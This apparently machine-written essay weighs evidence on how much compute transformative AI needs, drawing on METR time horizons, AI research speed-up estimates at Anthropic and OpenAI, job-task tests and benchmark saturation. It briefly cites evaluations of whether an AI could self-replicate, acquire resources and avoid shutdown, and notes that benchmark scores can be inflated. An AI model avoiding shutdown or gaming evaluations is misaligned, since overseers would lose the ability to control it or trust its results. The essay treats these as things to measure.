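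The baseline was easy to beat because platform users had picked its questions out of interest, not for their bearing on extinction. The sample was also tiny, so one enthusiastic respondent could raise a question's average. At least one respondent learned almost nothing from each question. The scores also depend on what forecasters say they would do when the answers come, and the first are due in 2030.

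Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, applied the same measure to people who disagreed. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The two groups proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

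The researchers also calculated how much knowing the answer to each question would reduce disagreement between a skeptic and a worried participant, on average. The best question was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The worried group gave this finding a 25% chance and the skeptics 1%. A positive finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

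For the median participant in both groups, several popular topics had no value as evidence, including whether US growth would average more than 4% from 2023 to 2030. Growth and capability may still help a forecaster judge the compute requirement, though. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow, so evidence of faster progress could do little to settle their dispute. The low and high views of the compute requirement disagree about how soon such an AI is possible, and capability evidence bears on that directly.

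The study does apply here in one respect. Someone who gives U a 0.1% chance cannot consistently put more than a 10% chance on ever raising that estimate above 1%, so no question will look very informative to them. Likewise, a forecaster who is nearly certain of a high requirement will see little value in any of the indicators below until one gives a surprising result.

### Ten times the compute, same algorithms

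The most direct test of a compute requirement would be to train two models with the same recipe, give one of them ten times the compute, and compare them on tasks that models still fail. Outsiders cannot do this for the leading models of 2026, because developers don't publish how much compute they used.

By a rough estimate, a tenfold increase in compute would lengthen METR's time horizon at 80% success about 3.4 times. The estimate starts from Ho and colleagues' slope for Meta's LLaMA models, on which ten times the compute raises a model's score by 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on that scale, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts them at 125.8 and 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks in a similar way. If the two scales line up, ten times the compute corresponds to about 9 ECI points. By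 Naam's rule of thumb, about 5 points go with a doubling of the horizon, which gives the 3.4-fold increase. Three tenfold increases in compute would turn a three-hour horizon into one of about three working weeks.

The estimate combines three approximations, and the slope comes from models much smaller than today's largest. A measurement on frontier models would replace all three approximations. If the gain stayed at about 9 points and extended to work that needs judgement, it would favour the low view by perhaps 2 to 1. A gain of less than half that would favour the high view by perhaps 3 to 1, since closing the remaining gap by scaling would then take far more compute. These factors, like the others in this section, are rough judgements. A company could publish only flattering comparisons, so outsiders should want the results for every model size it trained.

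### The 80% time horizon

METR's tasks are now too short to measure the 50% horizon reliably, but they can still measure the 80% horizon, which is shorter. METR's estimate of the 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, and Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, shows how imprecise the 50% estimate can be near the limit of the tasks. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could set an upper bound. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration early this year could have been a statistical artifact.

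From three hours in March 2026, the 80% horizon would grow to about three working weeks by the end of 2027 if it doubled every four months, and to about three working days if it doubled every seven. These outcomes are far enough apart to tell which is happening, provided that METR has tasks that long by then. Kinniment and colleagues have started adding longer and more open-ended tasks.

The larger worry is that METR's tasks leave out features of real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its staff's peers. METR itself lists several differences from real work: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks punish mistakes or require economising on a scarce resource. These features make it easier for developers to train models for such tasks, so the horizon could rise quickly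 even if the compute requirement for TAI were very high.

Time horizons measured on real work inside AI companies are harder to inflate. Starting from Naam's figure of 16 minutes at OpenAI in October 2026, a four-month doubling time would give about 3 hours by the end of 2027, and a seven-month doubling time about 1 hour. Reaching 3 hours by then would favour the low view by about 2 to 1, and staying under 1 hour would favour the high view by about as much. The company still chooses which tasks to count and supplies the data, so a sudden change in its method should be a reason for suspicion.

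### How much AI speeds up AI research

Of the five candidates, this one has the most new evidence, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. The increase is also weak evidence about how much faster the work gets done, because the index measures only who does it.

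According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the factor matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI compresses two years of progress into one.

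METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR's own estimate of a 1.9x speed-up, published the same day, comes from outsiders but rests on Anthropic's data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on choices in the analysis, and it dropped to 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. METR says the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores understate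 how good its models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Naam is less convinced, because Anthropic was also catching up with the frontier. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR found that training compute was not the cause, but other inputs could be. Readers cannot settle the question because of Anthropic's redactions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements about the 80% estimate.

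ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees with many of METR's conclusions and promises Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says the full explanation would help others go faster. He also notes METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

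The result surprised some well-informed people. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

OpenAI also relied on its own measurements when it announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, two months after the announcement OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly deployed model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework.

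Independent evidence on open-ended research is scarcer and less favorable. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A second run of one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. The study covers only two papers, and both companies have released stronger models since July. But it tests whether an expert would accept the finished research, which the companies' own figures mostly don't measure.

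A faster pace of research can also bring TAI closer without being evidence about how much compute it needs. If the whole industry sped up by 1.9x and each OOM of effective compute still added as many index points as it does now, developers would cover 3 OOM in about 16 months instead of 31. At 1.4x, they would need 22 months. A forecaster who estimates that the requirement is 6 OOM away would also have to bring their date forward, but would have no reason to change their estimate of the requirement.

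The speed-up therefore currently favours the low view by only about 1.5 to 1, and the default factor for partial success already includes most of that. A larger speed-up would be stronger evidence, because Cotra's 2022 bar for TAI is AI that automates most machine-learning research. If independent reviewers found a speed-up of at least 3x at two or more developers by the end of 2027, that result might have had a 40% chance under the low view and 10% under the high view, a Bayes factor of 4. If the best estimates fell below 1.5x, the factor might be 2.5 in favour of the high view.

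### Whole jobs

Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is the strongest current result on paid work. Both views probably expect the top score to pass 90% by the end of 2027, because it has been climbing fast and the index covers self-contained projects. Passing 90% would therefore favour the low view by only about 1.3 to 1.

Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's tasks is more informative, since no model has met the standard for an employee. Under the high view, finding out what the task is, asking colleagues and noticing mistakes are the abilities likely to lag behind. The chance that models meet the standard on most of the tasks by the end of 2027 is perhaps 60% under the low view and 15% under the high view, so success would favour the low view by a factor of 4. Failing again would favour the high view by about 2 to 1.

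This test is also the hardest indicator to game, as long as the employer judges the work as it would judge a person's and changes the tasks regularly. The same test at twenty companies in different industries would deserve much more weight than one at Epoch AI alone. Companies considering replacing staff already have a reason to run it.

### A plateau despite more compute

Frontier progress shows no sign of a plateau so far. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 166, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5 scored 150 thirteen months before Astra, so the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year. Progress is uneven across fields, since Astra sets the record on mathematics but trails Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

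Suppose the frontier plateaued, rising by less than 5 points a year for eighteen months while developers increased training compute tenfold. The low view might give this a 5% chance and the high view 25%, so a plateau would favour the high view by 5 to 1. The absence of a plateau would favour the low view by only 95 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1. We should therefore expect a series of small updates toward a low requirement from this indicator, and perhaps one large update the other way. Years without TAI also provide small updates, but toward a high requirement, and the arrival of TAI would be a large update toward a low one.

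The condition about compute is essential. If scores stalled because companies had paused training, as OpenAI did in September, the stall would not be evidence about how much compute transformative AI needs. The same is true if scores stall because the tests have no harder questions left.

### Why a perfect score proves little

Benchmark saturation usually sounds like evidence that TAI is near. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments on which the best model scored under 1% in March.

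People who hold either the low or the high view of the compute needed for TAI would expect developers to saturate any test with clear goals and quick scoring. If the low view gave this a 95% chance and the high view 90%, seeing it happen would give a Bayes factor of less than 1.1, and learning whether it happened would, on average, resolve less than 1% of an observer's uncertainty about which view is right. A perfect score also doesn't show how far a model's abilities exceed the test, so a system one OOM short of TAI can get the same score as one five OOMs short.

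ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend heavily on the setup. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with software scaffolding that OpenAI had designed for it, and 62.7% with the neutral scaffolding that ARC Prize uses for every developer. ARC Prize notes that its closed puzzles do not capture the open-endedness of the real world and that saturating them would not prove AGI.

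The history of benchmarks supports the same conclusion. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. It also argues that each new test starts a new scale, so a series of saturated tests gives no long-run trend to extend. The time horizon and the ECI were attempts to fix this, and their growth rates carry more weight than any single score. The speed at which tests saturate is also somewhat informative, but mostly about the pace of progress.

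### How interim predictions have fared

The record so far is short, but it shows that interim predictions can fail visibly. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The project later graded its predictions and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate it later raised to about 75%. An event that the scenario placed two years after publication would come after about 3.1 years at 65% of the pace, and after about 2.7 years at 75%. Readers could therefore correct the scenario's dates long before those dates arrived.

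Whether AI 2027 has been too fast or too slow so far depends on the measure. Naam finds that it overestimated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that models can do at an 80% success rate. AI 2027 had warned that benchmark tasks and real tasks might differ greatly. On the speed-up of research, thezvi thinks that Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario.

Other forecasters have tended to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel did so on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and the institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon did better. They ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of 2026, and the measured horizon is already 3 hours 6 minutes.

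These results are better evidence of how well forecasters judge the pace of progress than of how much compute transformative AI needs. A forecaster can be right about next year's time horizon and wrong about the compute requirement by five orders of magnitude, so a good record on benchmarks should raise trust in their growth rates before it raises trust in their TAI date.

### The indicators side by side

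The table lists results that an observer might see by the end of 2027, with a Bayes factor for each. The Bayes factors are all judgements. The indicators are not independent, because a single improvement in models could move all of them. If every indicator favoured the low view, multiplying the factors would give about 80 to 1, but about 10 to 1 seems more defensible. Starting from even odds, that would raise the probability of the low view to about 91%.

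| Indicator | Reading now | Result favouring a low requirement | Result favouring a high requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold compute, same algorithms | About 9 ECI points, extrapolated from small models | Gain holds at the frontier, including on judgement: 2 | Gain less than half as large: 3 |
| 80% time horizon on real research tasks | 16 minutes at OpenAI, 9 at Google (company data, Naam's estimates) | 3 hours or more: 2 | Under 1 hour: 2 |
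| Speed-up of AI research | 1.9x at Anthropic, 1.4x with all developers' models included (METR) | 3x or more at two developers, checked independently: 4 | Under 1.5x: 2.5 |
| Whole jobs | 41.3% of freelance projects; no model meets Epoch's standard for an employee | Most of Epoch's tasks done to an employee's standard: 4 | Standard still not met: 2 |
| Plateau while compute grows | None; about 15 ECI points a year | No plateau: 1.3 | Under 5 points a year for 18 months, with ten times the compute: 5 |
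| Saturated benchmark | ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 near 100% | Another test saturated: under 1.1 | A new, checkable test resists for two years: 2 |
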